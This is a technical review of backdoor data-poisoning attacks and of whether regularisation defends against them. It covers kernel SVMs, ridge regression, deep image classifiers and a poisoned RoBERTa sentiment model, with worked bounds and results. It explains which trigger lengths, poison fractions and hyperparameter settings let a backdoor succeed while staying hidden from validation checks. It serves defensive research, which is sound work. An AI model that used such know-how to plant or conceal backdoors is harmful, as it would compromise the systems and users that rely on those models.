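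The strongest possible 3 by 3 patch changes nine pixels from 0 to 1, so ‖δ‖² = 9 and the trigger's length is 3. The table gives the smallest norm, calculated from the inequality, that would let a change of a given length move a score from −1 to +1.

| Change to the image | Length | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch | 3 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 2.35 |
| 6 by 6 patch | 6 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 1.55 |
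| Swap for an image 10 away | 10 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 1.42 |

Norms at least this large are necessary for the flip but not sufficient, because w must also point in the right direction, and training has to find that direction.

Only the trigger's length matters here, not its shape. An overlay that changes all 784 pixels by about 0.11 has the same length as the 3 by 3 patch but is much harder to see. Cinà and colleagues used random patches, which are shorter than a fully bright one. If the nine values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical length would be about 1.7, and the required norm at γ = 0.0005 would rise to about 36.

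The kernel's shape also matters. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/ℓ), uses the distance itself instead of its square, so similarity drops quickly even for tiny changes. At the same ℓ of 31.6, the 3 by 3 patch needs a norm of only 4.7. Reverdi and colleagues prove that a kernel that depends only on x − x′ limits the effect of small changes in proportion to their size only if its component frequencies have finite variance. The Laplace kernel does not meet this condition. A wide kernel therefore protects well against small triggers only if it is also smooth.

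### Room for a robust classifier

The last row of the table shows why a robust classifier can exist. Suppose a 7 and a 1 are 10 apart, the distance between two images that differ completely in 100 pixels. At γ = 0.0005, giving them scores of −1 and +1 takes a norm of at least 6.4, less than a third of the 21.1 required for the patch. A norm between these two values is large enough to separate the digits but too small for the trigger to move a score from −1 to +1.

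The penalty λ limits the norm of an SVM that minimises ½‖f‖² + C · (sum of the losses), where C = 1/λ. A classifier that scores every image 0 has a norm of 0 and a loss of 1 on each of the n training images, so its total is nC. The trained SVM's total can be no higher, so ‖f‖² ≤ 2nC = 2n/λ. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses this comparison for any convex loss.

The strongest penalty in the RBF experiments of Cinà and colleagues was λ = 100, or C = 0.01. With 1,500 training images, the norm is then at most 5.5. At γ = 0.0005, the patch can change a score by at most 0.52, while the scores of two digit images a distance of 10 apart can differ by up to 1.7. If λ is lowered to 1 at the same γ, the limit on the norm rises to 55 and the limit on the patch's effect rises to 5.2, so the inequality no longer rules out the attack. It also doesn't rule out the attack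 at λ = 100 and γ = 0.05, where the limit on the patch's effect is 4.7.

Raising λ lowers the limits for the patch and the real digits in the same proportion, but the ratio of the digits' limit to the patch's depends on γ. For the 3 by 3 patch, the ratio is 3.3 at γ = 0.0005 and 1.7 at γ = 0.05, and it can't exceed the ratio of their lengths, 10 to 3, however wide the kernel is. For the 6 by 6 patch, it falls from 1.7 to 1.1 between the same two values of γ. This fits the experimental finding that a larger trigger leaves fewer robust settings.

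This calculation covers only one image at a time, but a useful trigger has to work on many. Suppose 150 images have dark corners and each is 10 away from every other. At γ = 0.0005, raising all 150 scores by 2 with the same patch takes a norm of at least 21.6, hardly more than for a single image, because a wide kernel makes the classifier almost linear and one rule about the corner works for every image. With the narrower kernel at γ = 0.05, the norm has to be at least 20.3, compared with 2.35 for a single image, because what the classifier learns about the patch on one image hardly carries over to another.

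Narrow kernels are therefore probably vulnerable because they already need a large norm for the real task, not because they can learn a general trigger with a small norm, as their low figures might suggest. If no two training images were at all similar, fitting n labels exactly would take a norm of √n (39 for 1,500 images), whatever the labels were, so a mislabelled image would add no more to the norm than a correctly labelled one. This would also explain why Cinà and colleagues saw no noticeable increase in norm when weakly penalised classifiers with narrow kernels learned the backdoor.

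*A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the norm argument to deep networks and derives a guarantee on test error when an adversary can change each image by a limited amount. The guarantee is useful only if the network's norm can be estimated well. Reverdi and colleagues calculate the second factor for an infinitely wide two-layer network with random Gaussian weights in its first layer, where training changes only how the network combines the random features. Ordinary deep networks also learn their features, so a trigger that changes the pixels only slightly can greatly change the features that the last layer uses.

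### Why small groups shrink more

The norm penalty affects a backdoor differently from the real task because fewer examples support the backdoor. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) derives this effect for kernel ridge regression with nearly identical poisoned examples.

Granziol's version of ridge regression averages the squared error over the n training examples, so the weights are α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y. Suppose m poisoned examples sit at nearly the same point ζ and share the label y. Suppose also that the clean examples have a negligible effect there. By symmetry all the poisoned examples get the same weight a, and the equation for each of them becomes

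nλ·a + k(ζ, ζ)·m·a = y

Solving for a and multiplying by m gives their total weight, m·y/(nλ + k(ζ, ζ)m). The score of a triggered test image x₀ then shifts by

k(x₀, ζ) · y · m/(nλ + k(ζ, ζ)m)

The first factor is the similarity between the test image and the poisoned group. The last factor measures how much of the label remains after the penalty, and for an RBF kernel it is m/(nλ + m). This is the fraction σ/(σ + λ) from kernel ridge regression, with nλ in place of λ. Here σ = m because the kernel matrix of m identical examples has m as its only non-zero eigenvalue.

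The same formula applies to a tight group of clean examples. For example, a training set of 1,500 images could contain 150 poisoned images and 675 clean images from each class.

| λ (averaged loss) | Surviving share, 150 poisoned | Surviving share, 675 clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With a weak penalty, both groups keep almost all of their label. At λ = 1, the poisoned group keeps 9% and the clean group 31%. As λ grows, the ratio of the clean group's share to the poisoned group's approaches the ratio of the group sizes, 4.5, but both shares become small.

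Since m = pn, the share of the backdoor's effect that survives is p/(p + λ). At a poison fraction of 1%, a λ of 0.01 halves the effect, while the model's output for a clean class is still 98% of its label. At 10%, halving the effect takes a λ of 0.1, which reduces the clean output to 82%. An attacker can recover some of the lost effect by adding poisoned examples. Doubling their number almost doubles the effect while m is far below nλ, but adding more makes little difference once m is well above nλ.

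### Shrinking a score doesn't change its sign

The formula doesn't explain how the penalty could stop an attack on a classifier, which uses only the sign of the score. A poisoned group that keeps 9% of its label still gives triggered images a score with the attacker's sign. If clean examples had no effect at the trigger, the attack would succeed at every λ. The penalty can defeat the attack only if the triggered image stays similar enough to its true class for the clean examples to outweigh the poison, which Granziol's assumption rules out.

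Overlap between the groups takes only one more equation to include. Let M clean images of the true class have the label −1 and m poisoned images the label +1, and let s be the similarity between the two groups. Write A and B for the total weight on each group. The ridge conditions are

(1 + nλ/M)·A + s·B = −1

s·A + (1 + nλ/m)·B = +1

A triggered image has the score B + s·A. Solving the equations shows that this score has the same sign as

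1 − s² + nλ/M − s·nλ/m

A positive value means that the attack works. With almost no penalty, the 1 − s² term determines the sign, and the attack always works. With a very strong penalty, the last two terms determine the sign, and the attack fails if s·M is larger than m. The classifier then behaves like a vote in which each training example is weighted by its similarity to the image. For the 3 by 3 patch at γ = 0.0005, s is 0.996, so the 675 clean images have a total weight of 672, against 150 for the poisoned images.

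The table gives the smallest nλ that defeats the attack in this simplified setting, with M = 675 and m = 150. (The quantity nλ is the penalty for a summed squared loss.)

| Trigger | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch | 1.7 | 214 |
| 6 by 6 patch | 7.0 | no value is enough |

Widening the kernel lowers the penalty required for the small patch by a factor of more than 100. At the larger γ, the 6 by 6 patch reduces the similarity to 0.17. This leaves the clean images with only 112 votes, fewer than the poison has, so no penalty can help.

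The other class complicates this, because it already has the label that the attacker wants. If it is 10 away, penalties from about 2 to about 270 stop the 3 by 3 patch at γ = 0.0005. At higher penalties the attack works again, and from about 290 the model also misclassifies clean images of the attacked class. This happens because more training examples carry the label +1 than −1, and in this version, which has no constant b, a wide kernel with an extreme penalty no longer separates the groups. So in this model the robust settings form a range, and a defender can overshoot it.

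An even smaller example, with one clean image and a copy carrying the 3 by 3 patch, shows the effect of kernel width. If s is the kernel value between the two images, their kernel matrix has two patterns: equal scores, with strength 1 + s, and opposite scores, with strength 1 − s. A summed penalty of 0.1 affects these patterns as follows:

| Pattern | Share kept at γ = 0.05 | Share kept at γ = 0.0005 |
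|---|---|---|
| Same score for both images | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Opposite scores | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The backdoor needs the second pattern, and the wide kernel nearly eliminates it. Granziol proves that widening the kernel reduces the effective degrees of freedom, and it does so here. Granziol also claims, in the same theorem, that widening the kernel always worsens the fit to the training labels. That isn't true in general, because this wide kernel fits two equal labels slightly better than the narrow one does. The wide kernel helps a defender because it suppresses the second pattern without worsening the fit to equal labels. It would help less if the real task also depended on small differences between images.

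### Where the group formula breaks down

Granziol's formula rests on the assumptions that the poisoned images are nearly identical under the kernel, which favours a wide kernel, and that they are far from the clean images, which favours a narrow one. A stamped digit is only 3 away from its unstamped original but may be 8 or 10 away from other stamped digits, so no RBF kernel on raw pixels can make all the stamped digits similar to each other and also separate them from the clean ones.

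The calculation with two overlapping groups avoids the second problem but not the first. At γ = 0.05, two 7s that are 8 apart have a similarity of 0.04, so neither the clean 7s nor the stamped ones form a tight group. The figures for the wide kernel are therefore more reliable than those for the narrow one. With the narrow kernel, the number of poisoned images close to the test image probably matters more than the total number.

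A wider kernel also carries the poison's influence further, so under the formula alone it would strengthen the attack. If the triggered test image is 10 away from the poisoned group, the factor k(x₀, ζ) rises from 0.007 at γ = 0.05 to 0.95 at γ = 0.0005. A wider kernel helps the defender only because it also spreads the influence of the clean examples, which are more numerous. Granziol writes that a larger ℓ makes it harder for test images to count as near copies of the poison, but the stated condition is a distance much smaller than ℓ, which a larger ℓ makes easier to meet.

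When a backdoor survives under a wide kernel, it is harder to find. Granziol calculates how steeply the score changes around a triggered image, since a defender might look for unusually steep spots. If r is the distance to the poisoned group, the steepness is r/ℓ² times the shift in the score. At r = 3, this is 0.3 times the shift for γ = 0.05 but only 0.003 times for the wider kernel, γ = 0.0005, so the backdoor can change the answer without creating a noticeably steep spot.

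The assumption that poisoned examples cluster tightly is more plausible for deep networks, but the assumption that they are separated from clean examples is not. Granziol measured the features just before the last layer of a residual network trained on CIFAR10 with a poison fraction of 1%. Without the trigger, the average features of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 away from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to 1.1 to 1.8 and made the features within each class less spread out.

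The trigger had moved the average of every other class by at least 3.6 in feature space, most of the distance to the target class, so a small patch causes a large change at the last layer. The nearest clean examples now belong to the target class and would count for the attacker in the similarity-weighted vote. A penalty and a smooth kernel give protection on raw pixels because the attacker can't alter the distances there, but those distances can change when a network learns its features from poisoned data.

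### How much the poison can change the model

The formulas for groups of copies are exact only under assumptions that real data violate. An older result by Bousquet and Elisseeff needs no assumption about where the poisoned examples lie. They studied stability, which is how much a model's outputs can change when one training example is removed. They wanted to bound the gap between training and test error.

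For an SVM with averaged loss and penalty λ‖f‖², let Δf be the change in the model when one of n examples is left out. Because both models are optimal for their own data, 2‖Δf‖² is at most |Δf(xᵢ)|/(λn), where xᵢ is the missing example. With an RBF kernel, Cauchy–Schwarz gives |Δf(xᵢ)| ≤ ‖Δf‖. Together these give

‖Δf‖ ≤ 1/(2λn)

and no output can change by more than this. The bound seems to promise that each poisoned example loses influence as the training set grows, but that is true only for an averaged loss with a fixed λ. SVM software usually sums the losses instead. Matching the two versions gives C = 1/(2λn), so the bound on the influence of one example is simply C, whatever the size of the training set. A defender who collects ten times as much data and leaves C alone hasn't tightened this bound at all.

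The usual equations for solving an SVM contain the same limit. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses a version where each training example has a weight between 0 and C. The score is the sum, over training examples, of each example's weight times its label and its similarity to the input, so with an RBF kernel no example can directly contribute more than C. The stability bound also limits the total change to C after all the other weights have readjusted. Ridge regression, which uses squared error, has no such cap on the weights.

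Removing m poisoned examples one after another changes the model by at most mC. Combining this with the limit on what a trigger can do bounds the damage that a stealthy attacker can cause. If the poison shifted clean and triggered images equally, it would also lower clean accuracy. A good backdoor has to change the difference between f(x + δ) and f(x), and the poison can change that difference by at most

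mC · √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²))

The table gives this limit for 150 poisoned images and the 3 by 3 patch.

| C | λ = 1/C | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 128 |

At C = 0.01 and γ = 0.0005, an SVM trained only on two tight classes of 675 images each, 10 apart, would give them scores of about −0.33 and +0.33. The poison can add at most 0.14, which isn't enough to move a score across zero, provided that it doesn't also shift the clean scores. At the other settings in the table, the bound is large enough to allow the attack, but the attack could still fail because the bound assumes that all 150 examples push in exactly the same direction with their full weight.

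Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the result for SVMs without the constant b and leave open whether it holds for SVMs with b. Their guarantee on test error is informative only when λ is much larger than 1/√n, which is about 0.026 for 1,500 examples. The limit of 0.14 corresponds to an averaged λ of 0.033, only slightly above 0.026, so the theory may imply little about clean accuracy at the settings where it guarantees resistance.

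Gosch and colleagues replace loose bounds of this kind with a certificate for each prediction. They use standard software to solve an optimisation problem that determines whether any allowed poisoning could change the prediction. Because a very wide neural network trained with the SVM loss is equivalent to an SVM with a particular kernel, the certificate also covers sufficiently wide networks. In their setting, the attacker can alter the features of training examples and, for a backdoor, of the test example. The attacker can't change the labels, so the certificate doesn't cover the mislabelled images in the digit attack. It also takes more computation as the number of labelled examples grows.

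### What the data allow

The bounds so far take the model's settings as given. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) ask which triggers could succeed against a learner that can adapt to its data. Their attacker adds the same vector to every poisoned input and labels them all 0. They call the attack successful if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as the error of a model trained on clean data.

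Their main result says that a trigger works well if it moves inputs to a place where clean data are rare. Let r be the poisoned model's average error at predicting the poisoned data. Let h be the probability that a clean input lies further from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction, than a quarter of the trigger's length. For errors measured as absolute differences, and a trigger that is long enough compared with the distance between the classes in its direction,

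error on triggered inputs ≤ (r + h)/p

error on clean inputs ≤ (r + h)/(1 − p)

Lengthening the trigger lowers h, and so does pointing it in a direction in which clean inputs vary little. At a poison fraction of 10%, the bound is 10(r + h) for triggered inputs and 1.1(r + h) for clean ones.

If the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the best direction for the trigger is the one with the least variance, and the trigger's length has to grow like √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. It has to grow because the clean model's error falls with more data, and the attack's error has to fall too. Going from 1,500 to 1.5 million examples lengthens the trigger by only about 40%. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

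Wang and colleagues tested triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles on two-dimensional data, with 100 training examples and a poison fraction of 20%. They used a method that averages the labels of nearby examples with Gaussian weights. Longer triggers worked better, and the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance. On CIFAR10 images, increasing the brightness of a square patch from 15 to 30 on a scale of 255 raised the attack success rate against a residual network from 87% to 99%.

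The result for directions without variance is consistent with the norm-and-width bound because it depends on an assumption that a fixed λ and a fixed kernel width violate. Wang and colleagues assume that the learner's error on the poisoned data falls as fast as a clean model's error on clean data, which requires a learner that becomes more flexible as data accumulate. Under that assumption, even a very faint patch in the corner of a handwritten digit should succeed, because the pixels there are nearly always dark. But at γ = 0.0005, a patch of length 0.1 needs a norm of at least 632 to move a score from −1 to +1, and a penalised classifier can't reach that. A defender who sets λ and the kernel width in advance is therefore relying on the assumption failing.

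The two analyses also agree that the attacker's best directions are those in which clean data vary least, which are also the directions that ridge regression shrinks most. The poison weakens this protection by adding variance. Stamping a patch of length 3 on 10% of the images raises the variance in the patch's direction from zero to 0.81, and a longer patch or a larger poison fraction raises it further.

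Wang and colleagues left open how small the poison fraction can become before the attack fails, and conjectured that the answer depends on the learning algorithm. For kernel ridge regression, Granziol's formula suggests that λ must shrink at least as fast as p for the surviving share, p/(p + λ), to stay substantial. A defender who chooses the settings by their accuracy on held-out data may shrink λ this much without noticing. Wang and colleagues chose the width of their Gaussian weights by five-fold cross-validation, which tests each candidate on part of the training data. If that part contains triggered examples with the attacker's labels, a width that fits the backdoor scores better than one that resists it.

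## When does stronger regularisation fail, or help the attacker?

A strong penalty lowered the attack success rate in all 18 comparisons that Cinà and colleagues published for linear classifiers. But in the mathematical model of ridge regression in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025), a stronger penalty tends to help the attacker slightly, and it did too in some of the paper's training runs on photographs. Both results can be right, because the effect of a penalty depends on how strong the trigger is compared with the real differences between the classes.

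### Random data with one trigger

The model starts from n training examples, each a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the examples are labelled +1 and half −1, regardless of those numbers. The attacker takes a fraction p of the whole training set, all from the −1 half, adds the same trigger to each example and changes its label to +1. The victim then fits a ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖².

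Granziol and Flynn work out the score that this regression gives to a new triggered example. They use random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers. When n and d are both large, the score follows a normal distribution. Let t be the trigger's length and q the ratio d/n. Let u₁ be the average of 1/(σ + λ), and u₂ the average of σ/(σ + λ)², over the eigenvalues σ of the clean data's covariance matrix. Then

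mean = pt²u₁ / [(1 + qu₁)(1 + pt²(1 − λu₁))]

variance = qu₂ · [1 − p + p(1 + pt²/q)/(1 + pt²(1 − λu₁))²]

The attack succeeds if the score is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(mean/standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This mean is half the one printed in the paper. The proof drops the original labels because the positive and negative ones balance, but every poisoned example comes from the negative half, so the labels don't cancel there. Under the printed formula, a very long trigger would get a score of 2, although its training label was 1. The correction makes the predicted attack weaker at every λ but doesn't change whether success rises or falls with λ.

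For MNIST, with 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, q is 0.013. All the eigenvalues then lie between about 0.78 and 1.24, and for a short trigger the formulas are close to

mean ≈ pt²/(1 + λ + pt²)

standard deviation ≈ √q/(1 + λ)

The penalty reduces the weight on the trigger, but it also reduces the random weights that the regression has picked up from noise in the other directions, and only those can stop the trigger from deciding the sign of the score. With a poison fraction of 1% and a trigger of length 2, raising λ from almost 0 to 1 lowers the mean from 0.0385 to 0.0195 and the standard deviation from 0.116 to 0.058. The ratio of mean to standard deviation rises from 0.331 to 0.339, and the attack success rate rises from 63.0% to 63.3%. With the printed mean, the ratio rises from 0.661 to 0.677, and the success rate from 74.6% to 75.1%.

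A change of less than one percentage point hardly matters in practice. It is larger for a longer trigger:

| Trigger length | λ near 0 | λ = 1 | λ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.0% | 63.3% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 96.5% | 97.8% |

For the longer trigger, a very strong penalty cuts the attacker's failures by more than half. This happens because ridge regression shrinks low-variance directions more than high-variance ones, and the poison adds pt² to the variance of the trigger's direction, making it higher than average. At λ = 1, the regression keeps about 55% of the longer trigger's mean effect but only 50% of the standard deviation.

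Granziol and Flynn write that the attack's success rate doesn't always rise or fall steadily with the penalty λ, but that a larger λ tends to raise it for q near 0.013 and p near 1%. Comparing the two extremes of λ in their formulas shows that an unlimited penalty gives the attacker a higher success rate than almost no penalty, for any trigger, any poison fraction and any q below 1.

The poison fraction matters far more than λ. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% cuts the weight on the trigger about tenfold, while raising λ from 0 to 1 only halves it. Granziol and Flynn also found that attack success rose quickly with p and then levelled off, both in the model and in experiments on MNIST and ImageNet. These experiments support the model's predictions about the poison fraction, but they don't test its predictions about λ.

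### What happens when there is a real task

In this model the clean labels are unrelated to the inputs. The classifier gets about half of the clean examples right with or without a penalty, so the defender has no useful clean accuracy to protect. Untriggered examples have an average score of zero, so even a faint trigger makes the classifier choose the attacker's label more than half of the time.

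Real images don't start at zero. Granziol and Flynn also fitted a linear regression without a penalty to MNIST, after stamping a square of 2 by 2 pixels on 10% of the images and labelling them "0". They then tested it with only some of the four pixels switched on:

| Trigger pixels present | Images that changed to "0" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Each trigger pixel adds roughly the same amount to the score for "0", but an image's label changes only when the total exceeds the true digit's lead over "0". Two pixels are enough for about half of the images, so a penalty that halved the trigger's weight relative to the digit weights would cut the full trigger's success from 98% to about 48%. The success rate would not change if the penalty halved everything equally, because the true digit's lead would also halve.

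Adding a real task to the random model takes only one more direction. Suppose the two classes have their centres at −h and +h along one direction, the trigger points along another, and noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both. With unlimited training data, the sampling noise disappears and ridge regression has just two weights to find, w₁ for the class direction and w₂ for the trigger:

(1 + h² + λ)w₁ − pht·w₂ = h(1 − 2p)

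−pht·w₁ + (1 + pt² + λ)w₂ = pt

A triggered image from the −1 class has an average score of t·w₂ − h·w₁. Solving the equations shows that this score has the same sign as

p(1 − p)h²t² + (1 + λ)(pt² − (1 − 2p)h²)

If pt² is smaller than (1 − 2p)h², a large enough λ makes the average score negative, and the attack fails on a typical image. If pt² is larger, no value of λ makes the average score negative. In Granziol and Flynn's model, h = 0, so pt² is larger for every trigger.

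The table gives attack success rates calculated from these equations for h = 2 and a poison fraction of 10%.

| Trigger length | No penalty | Very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 59% | 8% |
| 5 | 87% | 34% |
| 6 | 92% | 59% |
| 8 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 98% | above 99.9% |

The penalty works well against short triggers and poorly against medium ones. At a trigger length of 8, it shrinks both weights by the same factor and has no effect on the attack. Beyond that length it helps the attacker, because the poison has made the trigger's direction stronger than the direction of the real task. The crossover length is t = h√(2(1 − 2p)/p), which rises from 8 to 28 if the poison fraction is 1%. An attacker with few poisoned examples therefore needs a much longer trigger to benefit from the penalty.

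These figures may also explain why the penalty worked on the handwritten digits. A fully bright 3-by-3-pixel patch has t² = 9, so at a poison fraction of 10%, pt² is 0.9. That would exceed (1 − 2p)h² only if the average 7 and the average 1 were less than about 2.1 apart, which is unlikely for such different shapes. This comparison depends only on the class averages, so it doesn't require the noise to be equal in every direction. On the photographs in the same study, a strong penalty weakened the attack but didn't stop it. A medium-strength trigger would produce that pattern, but those experiments didn't measure the trigger's strength in the features the classifiers used.

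### Weight decay and learning rate in a deep network

Granziol and Flynn also trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 210 epochs, varying the weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and the learning rate (which determines how far each training step moves the weights). At ordinary learning rates and low poison fractions, less weight decay lowered the attack success rate, as the random-data model would suggest. They describe this result only briefly and limit it to part of the range, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

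The effect of the learning rate is much clearer:

| Poison fraction | Poisoned images | Attack success at 0.01 | Clean accuracy at 0.01 | Attack success at 0.03 | Clean accuracy at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.4% | 84.9% | 77.2% | 88.9% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 70.5% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 90.2% | 84.1% | 95.4% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 97.9% | 84.2% | 98.6% | 88.7% |

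With 50 poisoned images, the lower learning rate nearly eliminated the backdoor, which succeeded only 2.4% of the time. It also lowered clean accuracy by four points, which means over a third more mistakes. Another 100 poisoned images would have raised the attack's success rate to 70.5%. At 1% poison, the success rate differed by only about five points between the two learning rates.

A second set of runs in the paper appears to have used CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, because clean accuracy was only about 50% to 71%. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the attack success rate was 52% at a learning rate of 0.01, 69% at 0.03 and 70% at 0.1. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced clean accuracy by more than 13 points, yet the backdoor still worked about half of the time. At the highest learning rate, the attack success rate was 2% with five poisoned images and 51% with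 fifteen. Near such a steep threshold, a small change in training can greatly change the result, so the gap between 2.4% and 77.2% on CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to other settings.

A lower learning rate and less weight decay both weaken a backdoor, even though the first restrains training and the second relaxes it. Batch normalisation, a standard part of residual networks that rescales each layer's output, may explain this. If a layer's output is rescaled anyway, shrinking all its weights doesn't change the network's predictions, so weight decay doesn't directly simplify the network's function. It mainly keeps the weights small, so that each training step changes them by a larger proportion. Less weight decay would therefore act like a lower learning rate. If that is the cause, the result for weight decay on CIFAR-10 has little to do with the result for ridge regression, even though both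 have the same sign.

Weight decay helped the defender in federated learning, where many participants each train a copy of the model on their own data and a server combines their changes. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies the case where an attacker controls some of the participants. According to the paper, weight decay by the honest participants hinders the backdoor because it suppresses large deviations in the weights. In a simulation with a small linear network, more training steps by honest participants also reduced attack success, and extra steps by the malicious ones could only partly compensate. Ordinary training applies a single penalty to the clean and poisoned examples together, whereas here the honest participants can pull the shared weights back towards zero in every round, so the attacker has to keep rebuilding the backdoor.

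### Regularisers that act on features

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested four regularisation methods that act on a network's last hidden layer or its output scores rather than penalising its weights. Logit squeezing penalises large output scores. Manifold mixup trains the network on averages of two images' hidden features, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. Contrastive loss pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Soft nearest neighbours loss also depends on the distances between features, but gives most weight to close neighbours.

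The test used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and photographs of five kinds of flowers. The trigger was a black square of 22 by 22 pixels in images of 224 by 224. Truong and colleagues replaced 10% of the target class with stamped images from the other classes, which poisoned about 2% of the training set. They trained 50 networks, ten per target class, for each method and for a baseline with none.

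Without regularisation, the average attack success rate was 82%. The most effective of the four methods, soft nearest neighbours loss, still left it at 51%, and its results varied widely between runs. Contrastive loss and logit squeezing reduced the average less, and manifold mixup didn't reduce it at all. All four methods affected clean accuracy only slightly. Many attackers could poison a larger fraction of the training data than was used here.

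These results are hard to connect to complexity. Logit squeezing is the closest to a weight penalty because it limits the size of the output, but it wasn't the most effective method. Soft nearest neighbours loss was, and the formula Truong and colleagues print for it rewards the network for placing images of different classes close together. Unless that is a misprint, this loss pushed the features in the opposite direction from contrastive loss, which also helped. Truong and colleagues didn't test weight decay or dropout (switching off random neurons during training), and they suggested squared-weight penalties for future work.

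### Choosing λ when the data may be poisoned

A defender has to choose the penalty strength λ without knowing the trigger or the poison fraction. Two papers by the same group treat this choice as part of the attack. In one of them, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually kept λ fixed while the attacker changed the data. That makes penalties look less useful than they are, because a real defender could respond to poisoned data by choosing another λ.

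In their formulation, the defender has a small set of trusted examples for validation and solves two problems, one inside the other:

choose λ to minimise L(trusted data, w*(λ))

where w*(λ) minimises L(poisoned training data, w) + the penalty with strength λ

The attacker knows all of this and picks the poisoned examples to make the loss on the trusted data as high as possible. The 2021 paper applies the method to logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extends it to deep networks and to penalties on the absolute size of the weights. Instead of retraining the model from scratch for each value of λ, the method calculates how the validation loss changes with λ over a limited number of training steps, then adjusts λ in the direction that lowers the loss. This makes it practical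 to give each layer of a network its own λ, although the search may settle on a value that is only locally best.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, a fixed λ reduced accuracy when there was no attack if it was too high, and let the attack do more damage if it was too low. The learned λ rose as the attacker added more poisoned examples, so the penalty was stronger when the defender needed it. In deep networks, the attack affected the later layers more, and separate penalties for different layers helped.

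These attacks, however, targeted overall accuracy. That kind of damage shows up on trusted examples, so the search for λ can account for it. But a backdoor attack can start to succeed while the validation loss barely changes.

Truong and colleagues, for example, attacked NasNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger. The attack success rates were 74%, 53%, 63% and 6%, but clean accuracy was 92% or 93% every time. A defender looking only at clean accuracy couldn't have told the attack that mostly failed from the others.

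Whether clean data contain any information about the backdoor depends on whether clean images vary in the trigger's direction. In the two-direction calculation they do, so any weight on the trigger adds noise to their scores, and the setting with lower attack success also has higher clean accuracy. For a trigger of length 3, clean accuracy is about 94% without a penalty and 97% with a very strong one. But a linear classifier can put a large weight on the dark corner pixels of handwritten digits without changing its score for any trusted example, so no amount of such data would show that λ is too small.

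Cinà and colleagues advise regularising as strongly as clean accuracy allows. This is sensible if the trigger is weak compared with the real task, but the calculation above shows that it can fail, or even help the attacker, if the trigger is strong enough.

A defender with trusted data may do better to train on it than to use it to choose λ. Truong and colleagues trained their poisoned networks further on clean images, using a quarter as many as in the original training set. The black square's success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 75% to 8% on the flowers and from 74% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy didn't suffer. After retraining, the attack on NasNet still succeeded 18% of the time on the flowers. Retraining was also less reliable against triggers that covered the whole image at high opacity.

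## Are backdoors harder or easier to learn than the real task?

Cinà and colleagues argue that a model has to become more complex to learn a backdoor. If that is right, the model should learn the backdoor after the real task, and a defender could stop training in between. But checking for a trigger, such as a patch in the corner, is a much simpler rule than telling a cat from a dog, so a model might learn that shortcut first. Anything that favours simple rules would then help the attacker.

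In experiments, pretrained language models mostly learn backdoors after the real task, while image networks trained from scratch mostly learn them before it. The difference probably depends more on how strong and common the trigger is, and on what the model has already learned, than on whether backdoors are complex.

### Backdoors that come late

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One of their triggers was a film title, "James Bond: No Time to Die". In the simplest version of the attack, they took 50 negative sentences containing the title, labelled them as positive, and added them to 67,439 training examples, a poison fraction of 0.07%. The finished model labelled every negative test sentence containing the title as positive,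 while its clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Clean accuracy rose quickly during training and then levelled off, while attack success climbed gradually. Stopping training earlier than usual therefore gave a moderate defence but lowered accuracy somewhat. Wallace and colleagues also note that a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success, so has no good way to decide when to stop.

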